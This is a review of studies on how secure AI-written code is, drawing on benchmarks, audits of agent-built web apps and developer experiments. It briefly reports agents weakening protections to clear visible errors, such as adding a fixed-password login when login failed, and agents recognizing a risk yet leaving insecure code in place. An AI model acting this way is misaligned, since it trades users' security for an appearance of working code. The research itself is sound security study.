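Wrongful rejections and wrongful passes can cancel out in a benchmark score. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, but the tests reject 10 of those and pass 10 of the 40 defective patches. The score is 60%, which matches the true share of correct patches, but one in six of the passing patches is defective.

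## Security tests of code that works

SWE-bench's tests check that a program does what its users want, but rarely check what happens when somebody attacks it. Security benchmarks therefore score each program twice, once with tests that use it as intended and once with tests that try known attacks. For the bill-sharing app, a functional test would split a dollar among four people. A security test would split a dollar among three, cancel the bill and check whether anyone had gained money.

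The security score means little by itself, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. A team would also reject a program that fails its functional tests, so that program's vulnerabilities would never reach a customer. The vulnerabilities that can become hidden defects are in the programs that work:

insecure share = working but exploitable solutions ÷ all working solutions

If 50 of 100 solutions work and 10 of those resist the attacks, 40 of the 50 working solutions, or 80%, are insecure. Benchmarks usually report the 50% and the 10%, and readers can easily misread "10% secure" as meaning that 90% of the working code is exploitable. A solution that passes the security tests may still have other flaws.

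Early research scored the security of code but not whether it worked. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, on 89 scenarios covering 18 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue. Vulnerabilities appeared in 40% of the suggestions, according to a later paper, *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the code worked, so the 40% includes suggestions that a programmer might have thrown away. The model is also long out of date.

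### Features that people first got wrong

In vibe coding, a person builds software by prompting a model and judges the result by how it runs, reading little or none of the code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the security of such code in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, first released in December 2025. They searched the histories of open-source Python projects for vulnerabilities that programmers had fixed. For each one, they took the version before the fix and had an agent delete the affected feature. Another agent then wrote a request for the feature without mentioning security.

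Each project's existing tests checked function, and the tests that came with the fix checked security. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original human code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. They also read all the security tests and rewrote any that required one particular implementation. The final set has 186 tasks from 100 projects and covers 79 types of weakness.

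Zhao and colleagues ran four models in each of three agent programs. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent produced the most working solutions, solving 57.0% of tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same program solved only 18.3% of tasks, but a smaller share of its working solutions, about 65%, were insecure. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have solved easier tasks, but its solutions were also more often secure on the tasks that all four models solved (30.4%, against 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4).

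One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that the response takes about the usual time. Claude Sonnet 4's version returned immediately. Both versions give the same answer, so the functional tests don't detect the difference. But with Claude Sonnet 4's version, an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist, and then target those people with fake emails or stolen passwords.

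Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a human programmer had originally written insecurely. The 79% is therefore not the rate for ordinary features, and it does not show that agents write less secure code than people.

### Attacks on running web applications

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers requests from the internet. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. After the functional tests, the benchmark attacks the running program. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the flaw is real, but an attack may also miss a flaw that exists. The best model in the published version, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

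That share was probably too low. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write new tests and attacks for the same scenarios. An attack was accepted only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. The new attacks matched or outperformed those of the human experts, which lowered the benchmark's estimate of how much code was secure. The same method was used to create 40 new scenarios. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, showed the same general pattern on these, and the hardest scenarios were difficult even for the best models.

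*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), from October, reports lower shares of insecure programs in three small runs of BaxBench. When a model received each of the 28 scenarios in a single request, 26 of its programs worked, and the attacks succeeded against 9 of those (35%). In two runs with a coding agent, the attacks succeeded against 7 of 23 working programs (30%) and 6 of 24 (25%). These runs used only two Python frameworks, so the results are not directly comparable with the original average. The first run also counted some programs as secure without fully assessing them. Of the programs it fully assessed, 39% were insecure.

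### Asking for secure code

One remedy is to tell the model to write secure code. The agents in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* already had a general reminder to consider security, so the 79% reflects a mild version of this remedy. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger versions with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. In the first, the agent chose the likely weaknesses from a list before writing any code. In the second, the researchers told it which weakness the task tested for.

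When the agent chose weaknesses from the list, the share of tasks with a working and secure solution rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share with any working solution fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When it was told the weakness, the shares were 15.1% and 55.4%, respectively. In both cases, more than 70% of the working solutions were still insecure. When choosing from the list, the agent picked about seven weaknesses per task, although there was usually only one to find, and it often missed the right one. Some solutions that had been working and secure also stopped working, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and neglected the feature.

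General instructions did little in *Broken by Default* either. Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow good security practice and guard against a specific arithmetic error. The average share of programs that their tool flagged fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. The share fell by 12 points for Mistral Large and rose by 2 for Llama 3.3 70B. It hardly changed on tasks that involved allocating memory, where the arithmetic error is common.

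BaxBench shows a larger benefit. In the October run with single requests, a reminder written to match the benchmark's attacks cut the insecure share from 35% to 15%, and the number of working programs rose from 26 to 27. Few developers could write such a reminder, because they would need to know the attacks in advance. Requirements drawn from a general security library cut the insecure share to 14%, but only 21 programs worked.

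Security guidance seems to help much more when it closely fits the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tests a method that identifies the weaknesses a task is exposed to, then gives the model advice about them. On one set of Python tasks, 90.8% of the code was safe with matched advice, compared with 40.1% when the advice covered randomly chosen weaknesses. On BaxBench, the method improved security but produced modestly fewer working programs. Zhao and colleagues, however, got a poor result even when they named the exact weakness, possibly because their agents had to fit a feature into a large existing project, where knowing the type of weakness does not reveal which line needs protection.

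### Proving that some input triggers a flaw

Somebody has to write the attacks for a benchmark like BaxBench. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions, can find a dangerous input without one. Blain and Noiseux used a solver called Z3 on 3,500 programs that seven models had written from 500 prompts. A typical flaw was this line in the programming language C:

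```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

It reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each. If the computer stores the result of the multiplication in 32 binary digits, it can count only up to 2^32 − 1 and then starts again from zero. The solver looks for a value of `n` that satisfies

(4 × n) mod 2^32 < n

One answer is n = 2^30 + 1. Four times that is 2^32 + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion. The extra numbers overwrite other memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it.

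Blain and Noiseux's tool flagged 55.8% of the programs, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. For 1,055 findings, a solver produced an input that triggered the flaw. The tool found the others by matching known patterns. The paper does not report whether the programs worked, so these figures do not measure how much working code is insecure.

The proof also shows only that some value of `n` causes the overflow, not that an attacker can get that value to the line, because the solver could choose any value for `n`. If another part of the program limits `n` to 1,000, the line is harmless. On most modern computers, C would also do this multiplication in 64 bits, which is enough for any positive 32-bit `n`. Blain and Noiseux ran attacks on seven of the findings and six succeeded, which shows that some flaws were real. They chose the seven as examples, so the result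 does not give a success rate for the rest.

Blain and Noiseux then checked whether six widely used code scanners would find the flaws. The scanners caught only 2 of 90 solver-proven flaws from an earlier round of 250 programs, and those two only because the same code contained another risky function. CodeQL, one of the more sophisticated scanners, caught none. The results differ partly because the tools define a flaw differently. CodeQL's overflow checks look for a path from untrusted input to the dangerous line, and a short program written from a prompt may not contain one. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind the tool they compared with the scanners. That tool had found all 90 flaws, so the comparison could not show what it misses.

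In the same experiment, Blain and Noiseux showed each of five models its own code with a proven flaw and asked it to review the code for vulnerabilities. The models recognized 70 of the 89 flawed programs. Mistral Large recognized all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o recognized 12 of 18. This suggests that a model can often spot a flaw it failed to avoid, which would make a separate review step worthwhile. But every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have gotten a perfect score. A team would need to know how often the models raise false alarms about safe code. The models tested are also old now.

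### Veracode's tests by type of weakness

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has repeatedly run the same 80 small tasks on new models. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) explains that in each task the model must complete a function from a comment describing what the function should do. Veracode's scanner then looks for one of four weaknesses. Veracode checks that the code's syntax is valid but not that the code does what the comment describes, so the results don't show what share of working code is insecure.

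The July 2026 round covered 11 new models. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), GPT-5.5 leads with 68% of tasks passing the security check, six models score between 50% and 53%, and Qwen3.7-max is last at 50%. The average across the more than 100 models tested so far is 56%, compared with 55% in the first report. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives these averages by weakness:

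| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break the encryption that protects data | 87% |
| SQL injection | Run commands on the database | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | Write false entries in the program's records | 12% |

Testing only the first two weaknesses would give a pass rate of about 85%, and testing only the last two would give about 14%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode chose. Models can avoid SQL injection by using a standard safe form of database command. Preventing cross-site scripting requires knowing where text came from and where it will appear, which a single function may not show. The scanner may also reject some functions that would be safe in a program that cleans the text before they use it.

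To invite mistakes, Veracode picked functions that have several correct solutions, at least one of which has a known vulnerability, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. Much everyday code never touches a database or a web page, so the 44% failure rate does not apply to everyday code as a whole. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) adds that the models were tested without the agents, safeguards and human review that a company might use, and that Veracode has an obvious commercial interest in raising alarm.

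### Newer models that reason before writing

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, which could help them notice flaws. In Veracode's latest figures, they pass 56% of tasks, compared with 51% for other models. The two groups contain different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap. The GPT-5 family allows a closer comparison, since its models with reasoning scored 70% or more, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason, scored 52%. MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing* suggests that OpenAI may also have trained the reasoning models on more secure code.

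The gain did not carry over to every later model. Veracode found GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 no better than GPT-4.1, within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent, but about 65% of each model's solutions were insecure.

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) extends the tasks from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* to newer models. Endor Labs sells a security add-on for coding agents. It uses 200 tasks instead of the revised set of 186, so its scores are best compared only with each other. The last column here follows from the two before it:

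| Agent program and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |

GPT-5.5 does better than the Claude models, consistent with its lead in Veracode's test. Its results also depend on the agent program. It solved many more tasks in Cursor than in Codex, but almost the same number securely.

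*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent results. The benchmark turns 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks. For each vulnerability, an agent had to write the missing functions, whole files or a larger part of the project from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then replayed a known attack against the finished program. The six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all used their highest reasoning setting.

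The models produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks with code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%, and the lowest share was 16.4%. These ranges imply that between about 66% and 82% of each model's working solutions were insecure. Agents that took more steps did not write more secure code, and the agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, so the tasks are harder than most. Several of them work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was tested and ranked in the middle.

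A team can have more vulnerabilities to find even when a smaller share of its working code is insecure. In Endor Labs' results for Claude Code, the share of working solutions that were exploitable fell from 86% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% with Claude Opus 4.8. But the newer model solved far more tasks, so the number of such solutions rose from about 39 per 100 tasks to 59.

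## Defects found in real repositories and deployed applications

Researchers choose benchmark tasks, often because people have already gotten them wrong. To learn which defects occur in ordinary use, several teams have examined public web applications and code published on GitHub. Much of this code probably never had a careful review, so it is better evidence of which defects people release than of which defects a good reviewer would miss.

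### Six common defects

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 public web applications that coding agents had written almost entirely. Several of the cases here come from their audit, and the others are made-up examples from the bill-sharing app.

Agents often leave out authorization checks, which decide whether a user may see or change something. In one application, an agent added a check to a new part of the program but left 11 older entry points open. Another application logged in anyone who entered a registered email address. The code had a comment about adding a password check later, but nobody added it. A test that logs in as a genuine user passes with or without that check.

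Code can also fail on an edge case its author did not consider. If someone in a group deletes their account, the bill-sharing app may look up their name, find nothing, and crash when it tries to display the name.

AI-written code may depend on packages that do not exist. Programmers install packages of other people's code by name from public registries, and a model may invent a plausible name, such as `fair-bill-split`. Usually the installation fails and somebody notices at once. But if an attacker has registered a malicious package under that name, the installation succeeds and the program runs the attacker's code. The attacker has to guess the name in advance, which is easier if models keep inventing the same one. Attackers have long used a similar method against people who mistype package names, by registering common misspellings.

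A hard-coded secret is a password or access key in the source code, where anyone who can read the code can copy it. In one of the audited applications, the agent stored a key to OpenAI's paid service in the code with each character shifted by one or two places, as the project's instruction file specified. Anyone with the code can reverse the shift and run up charges on the owner's account.

Unused code does less immediate harm. An agent might give the bill-sharing function a `currency` input because the request mentioned currencies, but never use it. The function runs, but a programmer who passes in yen will reasonably assume it handles yen. Duplicated code, like the three copies of the splitting function described earlier, can also mislead programmers.

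The hardest defects to notice are often swallowed errors, where the program hides a failure and carries on:

```python
def save_receipt(receipt):
    try:
        database.insert(receipt)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "Receipt saved"
```

The `except` line catches any error, and `pass` does nothing about it. If the database is full, the customer still sees "Receipt saved", and a test that checks only the message still passes. Deng and colleagues found a real case in which an agent called an encryption function, `createCipherGCM`, that does not exist. The call failed, but the surrounding error handling let the application keep storing secrets without effective encryption.

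### The same functions by people and by models

People make all of these mistakes too. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares how often they appear in human and AI versions of 507,044 Python and Java functions from open-source projects. Each function came with a short description of its purpose. An earlier dataset included a version ChatGPT wrote from that description, and Cotroneo and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder do the same. They then ran static analysis tools on all four versions. The table gives the share of functions in which the tools flagged at least one problem.

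| Author | Python: general defect | Python: vulnerability | Java: general defect | Java: vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 55.5% | 5.6% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

The ranking on general defects depends on the language and the model. Human code did best on security in both languages, though Qwen2.5-Coder nearly matched it in Python. The models wrote much shorter functions; in Python, ChatGPT's averaged 6.9 lines and the human-written ones 12.7. Adjusted for length, ChatGPT's Python code had about 20 security warnings per thousand lines, compared with about 7 for human code.

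Many of the general defects are harmless. Almost half of those in the human-written Python code were places where a programmer used a part of a class that its author had marked as internal. This breaks a convention, but experienced programmers often do it on purpose.

The mix of defects also differed. The tools flagged hard-coded credentials 784 times in the human Java code and between 901 and 5,199 times in each model's. Unused inputs were the most common warning in all three models' Python, with 213,264 for Qwen2.5-Coder alone. But human Python drew more warnings for failing to check for unusual conditions (13,157) than ChatGPT's (1,539) or Qwen2.5-Coder's (8,214). One of the most common warnings about human Java code (9,749 instances) was for catching every kind of error at once, as `save_receipt` does. Longer functions have more places for such faults, so these counts don't prove that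 people are more careless about errors.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the human functions came from popular projects, where other programmers had probably read and corrected them, while the AI versions were first drafts by models that could not see the rest of the project. The models are also out of date. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5 from April 2023, and a current agent can read the whole repository and run its tests. The tools never ran the code, so they could report no defects in a function that did entirely the wrong thing.

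### Code with an AI label

Researchers who study published code first have to identify which parts a model wrote. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, relied on programmers' own statements. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot" and found 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They dropped 586 files in which the phrase was not in a comment. Nearly half of those had matched only because "from" appeared in a package import.

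The scanner CodeQL flagged at least one security weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and lower for TypeScript. Schreiber and Tippe did not scan comparable human-written files, so their study cannot show whether 12.1% is high. Blain and Noiseux found that CodeQL also misses flaws.

A comment like "by ChatGPT" marks roughly where the AI-written part starts but not where it ends. In the flagged files, the first weakness was typically 43 lines below the comment, and a person may have written the weak line. Most programmers who use AI leave no such comment. Schreiber and Tippe acknowledge that those who do may more often be students or beginners, so the files may not represent AI-written code in general.

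Scanners flag far more code when the task is risky. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python programs from 26 prompts that each invited a known weakness. Two scanners found no problems in 54% of the first drafts by Claude Opus 4.8 and 31% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. These models are much newer than the ones that wrote Schreiber and Tippe's files, so their higher rate of flagged code is mostly due to the prompts.

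The most widely quoted comparison with human code comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review. *Our new report* (2025) covers 470 open-source pull requests, 320 of them partly written by AI. Those 320 averaged 10.83 issues each, compared with 6.45 for the 150 that the company treated as human-written, a ratio of about 1.7. Problems with logic and correctness were 75% more common in the AI group. No category of problem appeared only in AI-written code, and people made more spelling mistakes.

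According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, automated tooling reviewed the pull requests, and CodeRabbit sorted the results into its own categories. An "issue" is therefore something software flagged, and a programmer might dismiss it after looking at the code. The severity labels imply that the average human-written pull request contained 2.4 critical issues and 2.6 major ones, together 77% of the issues flagged in it. Few projects could work with that many serious faults in each change, so the labels probably overstate severity.

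A tool that raises false alarms equally often for both groups could still measure the difference between them. But CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, and a longer pull request gives a tool more code to flag. If the AI-written pull requests were longer, some of the gap comes from their length.

Mistaking AI-written pull requests for human ones has the opposite effect, making the measured gap too small. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026), an article sponsored by CodeRabbit, explains that CodeRabbit looked for signs of AI authorship, such as commit messages and files that coding tools leave behind, and assumed that pull requests without them were human-written. If a fifth of the "human" group was really AI-written and had the same average of 10.83 issues, the truly human pull requests would have averaged about 5.4, and the ratio would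 be 2.0 instead of 1.7.

In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani cautions that CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the result, but adds that this does not make its numbers wrong. CodeRabbit's report is reasonable evidence that automated review flags more issues in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, but much weaker evidence of how many real defects each group contained.

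### Applications that agents wrote almost alone

Deng and colleagues had firmer evidence that AI wrote the code they studied. Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds websites from written requests, leave traces in the repositories they work on. The researchers found 74,800 repositories with such traces and kept those where AI had made the first commit (a saved set of edits) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. Removing tutorials and very small projects left 9,041 applications. The typical one had about 8,000 lines of code and took eight days to build. The researchers then randomly selected 200 of the 984 web applications that were online.

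Four automated audits of each application, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the researchers separately examined each remaining case and kept it only if both judged it exploitable. These checks eliminated 44% of the possible vulnerabilities, leaving 1,186. Cotroneo and colleagues, and Schreiber and Tippe, counted warnings without such checks, so their totals may also include many false alarms.

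Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and half of those had six or more. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. The most common kind, broken access control (which includes missing authorization checks), affected 64% of the applications. To check whether the audit had missed anything, two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing its results and found nothing new. By the rule of three, finding nothing new in 20 repositories is still consistent with missed flaws in up to about 15% of the applications.

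More than half of the vulnerabilities (658) came from breaking a security rule that the request had not mentioned, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. Another 174 came from shortcuts suited to a demonstration, and 100 from fixing a visible error by weakening a protection. In one of those 100 cases, login was failing, so the agent added a way to log in with a fixed password. Only 13 came from invented technical details like `createCipherGCM`. This count may understate how often models invent such details, because most inventions break the program and somebody corrects them before release.

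Deng and colleagues then recreated 70 of the original tasks and gave them to a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra. The same or a similar vulnerability reappeared in 26% of the runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the rate to 11%, while a long prompt with technical instructions raised it to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did no better than Terra. Across all settings tested, the agent recognized the risk but left the insecure code in place in 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw.

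The 91% figure cannot be compared directly with any rate for human-written code, because Deng and colleagues did not audit a matching set of applications written by people. They found broken access control in 64% of the applications they audited, and they cite a rate of 3.7% from OWASP, an organization that publishes a standard list of web security risks. They warn against comparing the two rates directly, since they cover different software and come from different methods. Quick projects built without AI might also do badly if four AI auditors and two security researchers examined them.

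### Failures after release

Some of these flaws have exposed real people's data. In 2025, an official vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, described a fault in the databases behind sites that Lovable had generated. The fault has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Such databases should have rules that limit each user to their own rows, but the rules on the affected sites were too weak, so an attacker could read other users' data without logging in. In the bill-sharing app, this would let a stranger download everyone's bills.

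Deng and colleagues themselves found another exposure on a healthcare provider's website. Missing access controls left a large amount of customer information open, and a separate flaw let an attacker run commands on the server and take full control of it. They don't report that anyone stole the data.

In a third case, an agent wrote a feature that backed up an application's database to files, and left the user to keep them out of the repository. The user did not know to do this and published the files on GitHub, including people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced programmer would probably have excluded the files out of habit, so the exposure resulted from both the agent's design and the user's inexperience.

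Linking a large company's outage to AI-written code is much harder. The article that CodeRabbit sponsored on Stack Overflow claims that outages rose in 2025 as AI coding became mainstream, but concedes that the company cannot tie each outage to AI. Many other things changed that year too. Published vulnerabilities are also hard to link to AI, since a vulnerability record normally describes the flaw and the affected product but not who wrote the faulty line. A researcher has to trace each flaw back to the commit that introduced it and look for a sign of AI there. This method misses flaws in AI-written code that has no visible sign of AI, so its counts are likely too low.

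Surveys can cover incidents directly, but they collect opinions. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 American managers who help decide what software their companies buy. 94% rated AI-written code higher in quality than human code, yet 78% said that production incidents had increased over the past year, and 62% said their teams often or always released AI-written code without checking it line by line. New Relic sells software that monitors running programs, and it calls the gap between these answers a "strategic opening" for such products. The managers also reported more frequent releases, which would produce more incidents even if each release were as safe as before.

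The report also states that AI-written code causes about 1.7 times as many critical problems at runtime as human code. New Relic took this figure from CodeRabbit, not from the survey. CodeRabbit's tooling reviewed pull requests and did not measure what happened when the code ran. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then credited the figure to New Relic's study, so readers could easily mistake it for independent confirmation of CodeRabbit's result.

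## Experiments on developers' confidence in assisted code

Researchers can rarely tell from published code what its author thought of it. In an experiment, they can give an assistant to some programmers but not others, inspect everyone's code, and ask each person how secure they think their code is.

People often cite such experiments as evidence that code written with an assistant is less secure, that developers believe it is more secure, and that this belief leads them to check it less. Each claim needs its own evidence, because developers might write safer code with an assistant and still become overconfident, or be overconfident and still check carefully. The experiments described here produced conflicting results on security, gave weak support to the claim about confidence, and did not test whether confidence reduces checking.

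### Two early experiments

The best-known experiment was published in 2023 and used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly university students, short programming tasks, each with a security mistake that was easy to make. They randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone had two hours and could search the web, where earlier researchers had found plenty of insecure code that programmers could copy.

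One task asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called `/safedir`. The assistant often suggested a check like this:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(path)
```

In a file path, two dots mean "go up one directory", so `/safedir/../passwords.txt` passes the check but leads to a file outside the directory. A secure function works out where the path leads before checking it. A participant who tried an insecure function only on ordinary file names would see nothing wrong.

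The table gives the share of participants in each group whose answers had no security mistakes, and the share whose answers also worked correctly. Perry and colleagues dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Works and is secure, with assistant | Works and is secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
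| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

The pattern is consistent, but the unassisted group had 14 people, so one person changes a share by seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The paper also reports two different figures for the share of the unassisted group whose database code was open to SQL injection, 7% in the text and 21% in a table. The assisted group's 36% is significantly higher only if the 7% is correct.

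At about the same time, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write a shopping list program in C. The program stored its items as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. C programmers must manage memory themselves, so a wrong address or an overlong item name can create a vulnerability. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions, and half of them had an assistant that suggested code as they typed.

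Three of the researchers counted severe bugs in the code without knowing who had used the assistant. A bug counted as severe if its type was on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. The researchers then tested whether they could rule out that the assisted group had over 10% more severe bugs per line than the unassisted group. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed their tests (p = 0.06). In both cases, the assisted group averaged fewer severe bugs per line.

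### Why the results differed

Scoring explains some of the difference. Perry and colleagues judged whole answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line, a rate that falls when someone writes more code with the same number of bugs. The assisted students wrote about 13% more code. Their functions that passed the tests averaged 2.24 severe bugs each, slightly more than the unassisted group's 2.14. They also finished more functions, so their passing functions contained 278 severe bugs in total, compared with 180 for the other group.

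In both groups, a function that passed its tests typically had two severe bugs. Sandoval (2026) writes of the experiment in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that C "punishes everyone", and that a high error rate in both groups can hide a difference between them. Perry and colleagues' C task was also the only one where the assistant did not clearly harm security. The assistant often answered that task in JavaScript, and nobody copied its output directly. On the other four tasks, security depended on a few decisions, such as which encryption library to use, and the assistant often chose badly.

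The tools left different amounts of work to the participants. The assistant in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment suggested at most about 250 characters at a time, and the students typed roughly 60% of the final code themselves. Perry and colleagues gave their participants a stronger model in a separate window, where they could request a whole function and paste it in. These participants had two hours for all their tasks, while Sandoval and colleagues' students had two weeks for one program. Differences between the participants probably explain little, since both experiments relied mainly on students.

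The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Sandoval suggests that the result could reverse for server-side web code, where other kinds of vulnerability are more common.

### Professional developers with newer assistants

In a later experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. The researchers instructed everyone to pay attention to security.

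Jost and colleagues gave each working program one point for each of five protections. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that Gemini helped, but it gives no sign of harm. The largest gain was in password storage, which was unsafe in 40% of the programs written without AI and about 19% of those written with it. More than nine in ten programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend.

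In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account and count the unread messages. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

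Mousavi and colleagues found that Copilot made no significant difference to security. None of the programs they assessed was fully secure, with or without it. On the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the server's certificate matched the name of the server they meant to reach, so an attacker could pose as that server. There were 18 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards among the 22 developers who used Copilot and 19 among the 22 who did not.

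Asare and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with 25 students and professionals. According to Jost and colleagues, participants with Copilot wrote more secure code on harder problems in C, but the tool had no effect on easier ones.

The evidence that an assistant makes people's code less secure therefore comes mainly from Perry and colleagues' experiment, which used a model that is now long out of date. This is consistent with the high rates of insecure code in benchmarks, because the developers who worked without AI also wrote mostly insecure code. The later results may not apply to coding agents. The developers in those studies asked for code and assembled the program themselves, whereas someone who gives an agent the whole job may see much less of the code.

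### Confidence with and without an assistant

Perry and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed with "I think I solved this task securely" for each task. The assisted group's average rating was higher on every task, including the four where less of its code was secure than the unassisted group's. Among people with insecure answers to the encryption task, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. But only two unassisted participants had an insecure answer to that task, and the paper gives no significance test for the difference in confidence.

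Mousavi and colleagues asked developers almost the same question and counted how many disagreed, which was the correct answer for any program they assessed. Developers disagreed in 3 of the 44 ratings of work done with Copilot and 8 of the 44 ratings of work done without it. The difference was in the same direction as in Perry and colleagues' experiment, but it was not statistically significant. Some of it may have nothing to do with trust in Copilot, because more than half of the developers without Copilot failed to get the Gmail program working and so had an obvious reason not to call it secure.

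Jost and colleagues found little difference in developers' confidence with and without AI. On a seven-point scale, developers rated the security of their own programs at 5.23 on average without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The paper does not report a significance test for these ratings. The programs' actual security scores rose in the same order, so the small increase in confidence may have been justified.

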